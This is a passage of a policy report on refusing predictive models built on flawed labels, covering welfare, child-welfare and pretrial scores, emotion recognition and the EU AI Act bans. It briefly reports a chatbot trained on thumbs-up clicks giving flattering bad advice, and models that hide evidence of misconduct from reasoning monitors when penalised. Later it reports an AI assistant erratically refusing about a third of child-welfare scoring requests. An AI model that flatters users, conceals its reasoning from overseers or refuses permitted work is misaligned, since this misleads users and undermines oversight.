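| "Investigation worthy" applications | Possibly non-Dutch applicants | Yes, if only flagged applications get checks | Intrusive checks and delayed payments | Caseworkers with biases of their own | Amsterdam dropped the model after a pilot |
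| Foster placement or a new report | Families whom others report readily | Yes, investigations change outcomes | A child's death or a family's separation | Manual assessment | Allegheny kept its tool; Oregon dropped its own |
| Melanoma diagnoses | Patients with borderline growths | Yes, more biopsies lead to more diagnoses | Needless treatment or a missed cancer | Pathologists | Two doctors proposed a "disputed" category; builders still use single labels |
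| Psychiatrists' scores | Users in crisis | Yes, the chatbot learns what raters like | Possibly a death | A public rule, or raters without clinical training | Researchers want to keep clinical outlooks separate; OpenAI uses its own guides |
| Thumbs-up clicks | Users who need honest advice | Yes, strongly | Bad advice to millions, though the company can restore an old model | Other reward signals | OpenAI withdrew the update and kept the signal |
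| Penalties on written reasoning | Anyone who relies on monitoring | Yes, the model hides the evidence | Losing a way to detect misconduct | Penalties on finished work | Google declines to use them |

In each of these cases, someone needed outside information to find the flaw, such as a blood test, a second reader's assessment or details of how patients had got into the data. A good score on the recorded labels did not reveal it.

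The right response depends on why the label failed. When a measurement is missing but obtainable, the organization should collect it. Amsterdam had good reason to stop its pilot, but the failure did not show that faulty applications are unpredictable. The city could use random checks to find out whether a new model is worth trying. Hospitals that predicted spending already had most of the measurements they needed.

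When a construct is disputed, such as whether a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI, someone has to choose a standard before more measurement can help.

A signal may measure its target very well until a model is trained to optimize it, so better data won't fix the problem. The developer has to keep the signal out of the reward, or give it little weight and monitor an independent measure.

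Arrests and melanoma diagnoses are harder cases because the missing facts exist but nobody can collect them for each person. For pretrial detention, the test favors refusal because the label errors vary with where a person lives, and a mistake can make someone lose a job or allow a violent crime. For melanoma, it favors the third category because a classifier can still help with the moles on which pathologists agree.

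Child welfare is the hardest case to decide. Mistakes in either direction are very serious, and the label is weak. But screening without a score has a poor record too: before Allegheny's screeners had scores, they closed a quarter of the highest-risk reports. The test supports using a high score to prompt a second look, but not closing reports by default because of a low score, which may only reflect the effect of past investigations.

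### When the decision goes back to people

Defenders of the PSA pointed out that refusing a model leaves the decision to people who read the same records. Some defenders of prediction add that human reasoning is opaque too.

A model that replaces a formal decision procedure has to be compared with the whole procedure, including the appeal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, rejects comparing automated decisions with one person's judgment. Institutions usually decide on jobs, credit and college places through formal procedures, with set roles, stated reasons and chances to object. They adopted these procedures partly because individual judgment is inconsistent and hard to inspect.

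That reply is good where the safeguards work, but weak in the Utah counties where judges made the first decision from paper files without a hearing. Its strength also depends on the model. Zezulka and Genin argue that predictions used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as public reasons, which people could broadly accept as a plausible basis for action. The PSA's published points come closer to that standard than a judge's unexplained hunch does, but a secret formula with 137 inputs comes no closer.

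An institution that decides against a model can use simple categories or a lottery instead of relying on unaided judgment. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities mostly gave them out by category, such as health workers and people above a certain age. Wang and colleagues point out that people could understand these rules, argue about them and plan around them. Authorities could also use the rules to reward health workers for the risks they had taken, which would not have counted in a ranking by predicted risk of death. An institution could award college places or research grants by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit bail.

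Simple rules have weaknesses too. Well-organized groups can lobby for a favorable category, and a rule that detains anyone with two previous arrests has the same bias as a score built on arrests. An organization that refuses a model should also ask the seven questions about whatever replaces it. Amsterdam did part of this when it tested its caseworkers for bias, but it went back to relying on them without fixing the bias it found.

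### Benefits that refusal gives up

A flawed prediction can still be better than none. Wang and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kleinberg and others to predict which Medicare patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, too soon to benefit from it. Reallocating operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived past the year.

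Wang and colleagues object that for every futile operation avoided, nearly four people would wait because of a wrong prediction. But other patients would get those operations, so whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each patient would gain from surgery, which the model doesn't predict. The label is unusually reliable, since hospitals and insurers rarely mistake whether someone has died. The decision needs further study, but label quality is no reason to refuse to model this target.

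High accuracy can also make the benefits of prediction look larger than they are. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, 2024) summarizes a mathematical model in which a teacher or doctor can choose among several ways to help, and predicting the outcome alone rarely identifies the best one. A school may know exactly who will fail and still not know whether to offer tutoring, money or a quieter place to study.

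The best evidence that refusing would lose a real benefit is a trial that measures an outcome people care about and that depends little on the doubtful label, like the Colorado trial in child welfare and the Swedish one in mammography. A good result can justify a particular use of the model even if nobody can correct the labels. A trial can also show that refusing would lose little, as the one in Dane County did.

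An organization could therefore refuse routine use of a model and still allow a trial. The trial needs its own limits because the people in it bear the risk. Those limits are easiest to defend when the model's output can only lead to an extra offer of help, and hardest when its output could lead to someone being jailed.

### Selective refusals and the burden of proof

If the same objections apply to nearly every predictive system, whoever chooses which systems to challenge has a great deal of power. A company could demand impossible evidence for a competitor's tool, or an agency could object to unreliable labels only when a model exposes mistakes by the agency's staff. Even without bad faith, refusals can be erratic, as GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals to score children were.

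Asking the same questions each time and publishing the answers makes this harder. Coston and colleagues suggest that an independent board could review the written discussions, as ethics boards do for medical research, though they admit that reviewers would bring their own biases. Organizations should also decide what counts as failure before seeing the results. Otherwise, Coston warns, a team can keep changing the model, the features or the proxy until it passes a test. Opponents could also keep changing the tests until the model fails one.

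Wang and colleagues want developers and decision-makers to carry the burden of proof, so that civil society doesn't have to expose one harmful system after another. A company selling a risk score has the data and staff to test it, while a family under investigation has neither and may not know the score exists. A sepsis predictor from Epic, a large medical software company, supports their argument. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 when it released the tool in 2017. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and in 2021 outside researchers measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

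Requiring proof only for models can also protect bad practice, because a biased caseworker's decisions then need no justification. It makes more sense to require the institution that holds power over people to justify whichever procedure it uses. The Pretrial Justice Institute and the defenders of the PSA could then argue about the same evidence.

The proof required should rise with the stakes. An agency should have to show that its target measures danger before using it to detain people, but it shouldn't need a perfect theory of why people miss court to send them reminders. Wang and colleagues allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. That claim should also require evidence, because an institution that has never tried an alternative can easily say its tool is unavoidable.

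### Where a narrower use is better

A narrower use is better than refusal when it keeps most of the benefit and limits the harm from errors. A court could use a score for missed court dates to decide who gets a phone call or a ride. A wrong score would then waste a bus fare, whereas the same mistake in a detention hearing puts a person in jail. Similarly, Wang and colleagues would object less to a model used to reconsider surgery for only the riskiest 1% of patients.

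It also helps if the narrower use produces the missing measurements. The home testing kits for diabetes would do this if the program also sent them to some people with low scores. A court that detains everyone with a high score learns nothing about what those people would have done if released.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't make a use narrow if staff usually accept the score, or if a low score closes a file that nobody reopens, because the label still decides the case. The organization has to specify which actions the score may trigger and base those limits on the label's flaw. A foster-care score can send a report to a supervisor for another look, where a mistake wastes some of the supervisor's time.

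## How refusals are enforced, and how they fail

An agency that refuses to predict something, or limits what a score may trigger, needs that decision to last when its managers change or a vendor makes a new offer. Emotion recognition is a useful case for comparing ways to make such decisions last, because scientists have criticized it, a large developer has withdrawn it and the European Union has banned some uses. The software infers what people feel from their faces, voices or movements. Employers can use it to watch for anger or boredom among staff, and schools can use it to monitor pupils' attention.

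### Why a face is a poor record of a feeling

Developers often train emotion recognition models on photographs that raters have labeled "angry" or "happy". The intended target is what the person felt, but the raters saw only the face. A model can match their labels perfectly and still be wrong about the feeling, much as a network trained on dermatologists' opinions learned their mistakes.

In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on inferring emotion from faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether people usually make the expected face when they feel an emotion (reliability), whether they make it only then (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations (generalizability). The evidence fell short on all three. In Barrett's summary of one finding, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they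 are angry.

Suppose a worker is angry 5% of the time, scowls in 30% of angry moments, and scowls in 10% of other moments because of concentration or bright light. In 1,000 moments, the worker will scowl 15 times when angry and 95 times when not. Software that labels every scowl as anger will be correct for 14% of the scowls and will miss 35 of the 50 angry moments.

Later studies support the same conclusion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) reports an analysis of photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Actors trying to convey a feeling should, if anything, be easier to read than people at work, although posed faces are not felt emotions. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports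 two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere read emotions from faces in the same way.

### Seven ways to enforce a refusal

The table runs roughly from the easiest refusal to reverse to the hardest.

| Means | Who decides | What triggers it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own policy | The company | Its own doubts, or criticism | The company |
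| Review board | The board, if it has a veto | A proposed model or use | The board |
| Procurement conditions | The buyer | A purchase, renewal or breach | The buyer or its auditor |
| Pilot with a stopping rule | The agency, before the pilot | A result beyond the limit | Ideally, an outside evaluator |
| Public register | The agency that writes the entry | A plan to use a model | Residents, reporters and councillors |
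| Court ruling | Judges | A lawsuit | The court and the people who sued |
| Statutory ban | Legislators | A use the law lists | Regulators |

A developer can enforce a refusal through its own policy, as Microsoft did in June 2022 when it announced that it would retire the parts of its Azure Face service that inferred emotional states and traits such as gender and age. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalizing across regions and groups. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop. But the decision bound only Microsoft. Competitors could still sell the feature, and Microsoft could bring it back.

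A review board can help if it has the power to stop work. In 2019, the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022, Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers, although most of the board had advised against even a limited pilot. The company paused the project only after nine board members resigned. Boards that review American research on human subjects can veto or suspend a study, but an ordinary product launch doesn't usually count as research.

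Buyers can set conditions in their contracts, and Amsterdam has drawn up standard terms that require suppliers of algorithms to explain how their systems work and allow audits. To deal with bad labels, a buyer could also require the vendor to name the exact recorded outcome that the model predicts, permit tests against independent measurements, and report any change of target. Without such terms, the buyer may carry all the risk. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arkansas adopted an algorithm that sharply cut home-care hours for some disabled people. The state later paid $460,000 to settle with three of them, while interRAI, the algorithm's vendor, paid nothing.

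A pilot can enforce a refusal if the agency fixes the grounds for stopping beforehand. Amsterdam stopped its welfare-fraud pilot, but in its Algorithm Register entry it had promised only to determine afterwards whether the new way of working was better for residents. Under a firmer rule, an agency might require at least half of flagged applications to deserve investigation, and end the pilot if fewer than 80 of the first 200 do. A model that meets the standard would fail by bad luck in about one in 500 pilots, while a model that is right only 30% of the time would almost certainly fail. A written limit prevents a team that has spent years on the model from deciding afterwards that 35% is good enough.

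Registers don't stop a model by themselves, but they let people object before it is used. Johnson and colleagues report that Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public knew. Missouri, by contrast, published its plans for a home-care algorithm, so legal aid groups, researchers and nurses could estimate its effect on 1,200 patients before the state used it. Registers are less useful as a record of refusals, because agencies can leave out their reasons. Amsterdam's entry gives an end date of September 2023 but no pilot results and no reason for stopping, so another city that consults it would find only the arguments for the model.

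Courts can make an unwilling agency stop using a model. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that the government had to stop using a system for detecting benefits fraud because it violated the right to privacy. In Arkansas, a court invalidated the home-care algorithm, and the state dropped it about three years after the cuts. But lawsuits are slow and expensive. Johnson and colleagues report that in a similar case in Idaho, the residents' lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement. Judges also rule on rights and procedures, which a bad label may not violate. The American home-care rulings relied on due process and administrative law, so a state that gave proper notice and explanations might be able to use an equally poor measure of need.

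### The European ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has forbidden selling or using AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

Lawmakers gave two reasons in *Recital 44*, on the European Commission's website. The first is the weak scientific basis. The recital lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings Barrett and colleagues found. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education, where a wrong or intrusive reading could lead to unfair treatment.

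The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) cite the 2019 review and give a broad interpretation of the ban. Under this interpretation, the ban covers job applicants, volunteers and students taking admission tests as well as employees. It applies to inferences from faces, voices, posture or typing patterns, but not from the content of written text, so it would not stop an employer from searching emails for signs of anger.

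The guidelines read the exceptions narrowly. Medical use means therapy with an approved medical device, or help for people with conditions such as autism. Software that looks for burnout or depression among staff remains illegal. Safety means protecting life and health, not property. An employer could monitor stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but could not use the data to assess that person's work. Detecting a pilot's fatigue is legal without an exception because the law treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

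The scientific reason applies far beyond offices and classrooms. Under the guidelines, a call center may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees', although the software is no more accurate for customers. Only the second reason, power, explains the difference, and only partly, because the ban doesn't cover border officers, who have at least as much power over migrants as managers have over staff.

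In a 2025 consultation, several respondents asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration and other sensitive settings. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists the issue for further consideration, but the Commission saw no immediate need for a change. It cited a lack of evidence that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover emotion recognition where it is not banned, would fail to protect people. That is a weak reason, because those rules had not started to apply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027.

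### The European ban on predicting crimes

The AI Act also bans AI that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. *Recital 42* bases the ban on the presumption of innocence: people should be judged on what they have done. Its examples of characteristics include nationality, debts, number of children and type of car. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban probably covers a police tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

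The word "solely" keeps many uses legal. The Act expressly allows AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The guidelines also exclude from the ban forecasts about places rather than people, predictions about companies, and predictions of minor administrative offenses. The ban covers a neighborhood forecast only if the software then uses it to profile an individual.

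One of the Commission's examples of a lawful use closely resembles the American pretrial scores. A judge deciding whether to detain someone accused of a serious crime may consult a risk tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, together with their age group, income and employment. Whether the ban applies depends on the assessment's inputs and the human's role in it, not on whether the tool predicts crime or only arrest. The EU has therefore not refused the target that the Pretrial Justice Institute rejected.

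The Act's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance* addresses the problem of labels more directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems to state what their data are supposed to measure, look for biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and identify gaps that prevent them from complying with the law. A developer who followed these rules honestly would have to admit to using arrests as a proxy for crimes. But the developer is the first to judge whether that gap can be fixed, and these duties have been postponed to December 2027.

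Existing powers can be faster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to adjust or stop using OxRec, a tool the service used about 44,000 times a year to score the risk of reoffending. An investigation had found that OxRec relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The Commission's guidelines had cited the same tool as an example of how prediction could help law enforcement.

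### Enforcement by late 2026

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a page in an independent guide to the Act. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series. The post describes enforcement power as scattered among many national bodies.

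Sources disagree on when enforcement could begin. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, while the European Commission says the enforcement rules apply only from August 2, 2026. By the Commission's dates, the bans bound companies for 18 months before those rules applied. In May 2026, the Commission reported that countries were still appointing the responsible authorities.

The legal text is stable. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the July 2026 amendment did not suspend the existing bans, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows both with their original wording. The Commission's guidelines are less secure. They are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the exceptions more generously than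 the Commission does.

### Why organizations abandon algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. They searched incident databases, research papers and news reports and consulted activists, then built a timeline for each case and looked for common patterns. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms.

The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though not always in order. People discovered the algorithm or its harm, gathered evidence, publicized it and argued with the owner. The owner or an authority then made a decision, and if the algorithm was abandoned, people had to deal with the consequences. Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and few publicly explained why.

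The researchers also identified seven factors that affected whether and how quickly an algorithm was abandoned: whether it was a consumer product or a tool used on people who might not know about it, what its owner said it was for, how many other processes depended on it, whether the public had been told about it, whether outsiders could test it, how visible the criticism was, and what the law allowed. Chatbots were abandoned quickly because users saw the bad answers and posted them. Benefits algorithms lasted longer, partly because an agency that switched one off had to train people to do its work.

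The sample can't show how often organizations abandon bad algorithms, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation. It leaves out quiet refusals such as the celiac project, which the team dropped before anyone could complain. The comparisons between fast and slow cases are qualitative, but they suggest that exposure matters a great deal to whether an algorithm survives. This puts people harmed by a faulty label at a disadvantage, because a missed patient or wrongly ranked family often cannot see the mistake.

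### Four ways a refusal fails

The easiest way around a refusal is to rename the target. Pretrial tools label an arrest "new criminal activity", and Allegheny County's web page now describes a score trained on foster placements as the likelihood of harm. The European Commission anticipated this for emotion recognition. Under its guidelines, a company can't escape the ban by claiming to detect an angry "attitude", and inferring students' "interest and attention" also counts as emotion recognition. If a refusal only bans "predicting dangerousness", a developer can give the same data a new label. A refusal should therefore specify the recorded quantity and the decision it would inform, as in "no score trained on re-arrest may be used to detain anyone".

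The tool can also return through a vendor. Johnson and colleagues describe PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police. Palo Alto and other cities dropped it, but public records showed it still had contracts with dozens more. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company took the name Geolitica and dropped the word "predictive" from its slogan, which now promised "Data-Driven Community Policing". Another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023. The researchers count PredPol among their 24 abandoned algorithms because at least one customer gave it up, so the figure overstates how many disappeared.

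Exceptions tend to grow because each one gives people a reason to keep the equipment. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call center may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results never reach personnel managers or affect promotion. Once the system is installed, only an internal rule keeps it from being used for assessment, and employees may be unable to tell whether the company follows that rule. The exemption for national security is broader, since the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for that purpose. A system used for both national security and ordinary policing must comply, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the guidelines don't explain where one ends and the other begins.

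Finally, old scores and the decisions based on them can stay in effect after the model is dropped. In most cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the model's owner did not revisit past decisions. They found no sign that Oregon reopened child-welfare reports closed with the help of its score, or that employers reread résumés rejected by a hiring tool they had dropped. But British exam boards withdrew grades assigned by an algorithm and replaced them with teachers' assessments, and the Idaho settlement restored people's original care budgets. An organization that stops using a score should remove it from open files. Otherwise staff may keep consulting it, and someone may later train a new model on decisions it influenced.

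### Engineers and AI assistants who refuse

An engineer who refuses to build a model stops it from being built only if nobody else will do the work. If ten engineers could each build it and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, but other contractors continued the program.

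When another engineer could take over the work, an engineer can do more by writing down why the label is bad and sending the explanation to someone who can stop the project than by just refusing. A manager who reassigns the work then has to overrule a specific objection that an auditor or a court may later read. Engineers who could lose their jobs for objecting need legal protection.

AI assistants are even easier to replace than engineers. Without guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol declined about a third of requests for a child-welfare score. If each attempt is independent, a user who asks three times has about a 4% chance of being refused every time. Even if a company made its assistant always refuse, the user could switch to a competitor or run a model on their own computer. An assistant's objection, like an engineer's, is therefore most useful as a warning to somebody who can act on it.

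### When to reopen a refusal

A permanent ban rests on the assumption that nobody will ever measure the construct well enough, which may be wrong. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, published in 2024, used neural networks to analyze 45,231 videos of people's reactions and relate their facial movements to the emotions they reported. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is better than asking strangers to label photographs, because the people who had the feelings supplied the labels. But a pattern across thousands of videos doesn't show that software can tell what an individual employee feels at a given moment, and employees who know their boss will see the result have reason to hide or misreport their feelings.

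The AI Act allows such research because it exempts AI developed solely for science, but it gives much less guidance on what should happen if the research succeeds. The European Commission must consider each year whether the list of bans needs to change. It has set itself two conditions for a change, that a new harmful practice has emerged and that other laws don't cover it, but these only make sense for adding a ban. Removing a ban would require new legislation. By contrast, the Act allows a use to be taken off the high-risk list if it no longer poses a high risk and removing it would not reduce protection.

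The Commission also reports that most respondents to its consultation did not call for removing any ban. It counted those who skipped the question about the list as satisfied with the list, so the result is weak evidence of support.

Those who refuse to model a target should state at the start what would make them reconsider, and these conditions should match their reasons for refusing. For emotion recognition at work, the scientific condition might be that people with no stake in the product test it in real workplaces and find that it meets a minimum accuracy for every major group of workers. In the example of the scowling worker, if software caught 70% of angry moments and misread only 1% of the others, about 79% of its alarms would be correct. Meeting the accuracy condition would address only the first of the two reasons in the recital. A more accurate system could give a manager more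 power over staff, so lawmakers would need a second condition, such as giving workers control over whether to use the system and who sees the results.

Measurement alone is not enough to reopen some refusals. A company with a rule on whether its chatbot must say it is an AI could reconsider the rule if a trial showed that a different one led more users to get help, or if the people affected asked for a change. Arrest-based scores might be reconsidered if there were a way to check a correction for individual defendants, since they failed the ordered test for refusal on that point.

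Vendors can also exploit the conditions for reopening a refusal by resubmitting a product until it passes by chance. If a worthless product has a 5% chance of passing each test, a company that submits 14 versions has about an even chance that at least one will pass. The body in charge should therefore count earlier failures, require new evidence before each attempt, and confirm any success with a second test on new people.

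An expiry date is simpler but cruder. Johnson and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. A fixed term ensures the question comes up again, but if the ban lapses, the company can resume without showing anything has improved. A better rule would make the date a deadline for review and keep the refusal in force until the evidence meets the conditions. Even then, the first new use should be a pilot with its own stopping rule, because good results with volunteers may not carry over to a warehouse or a call center.
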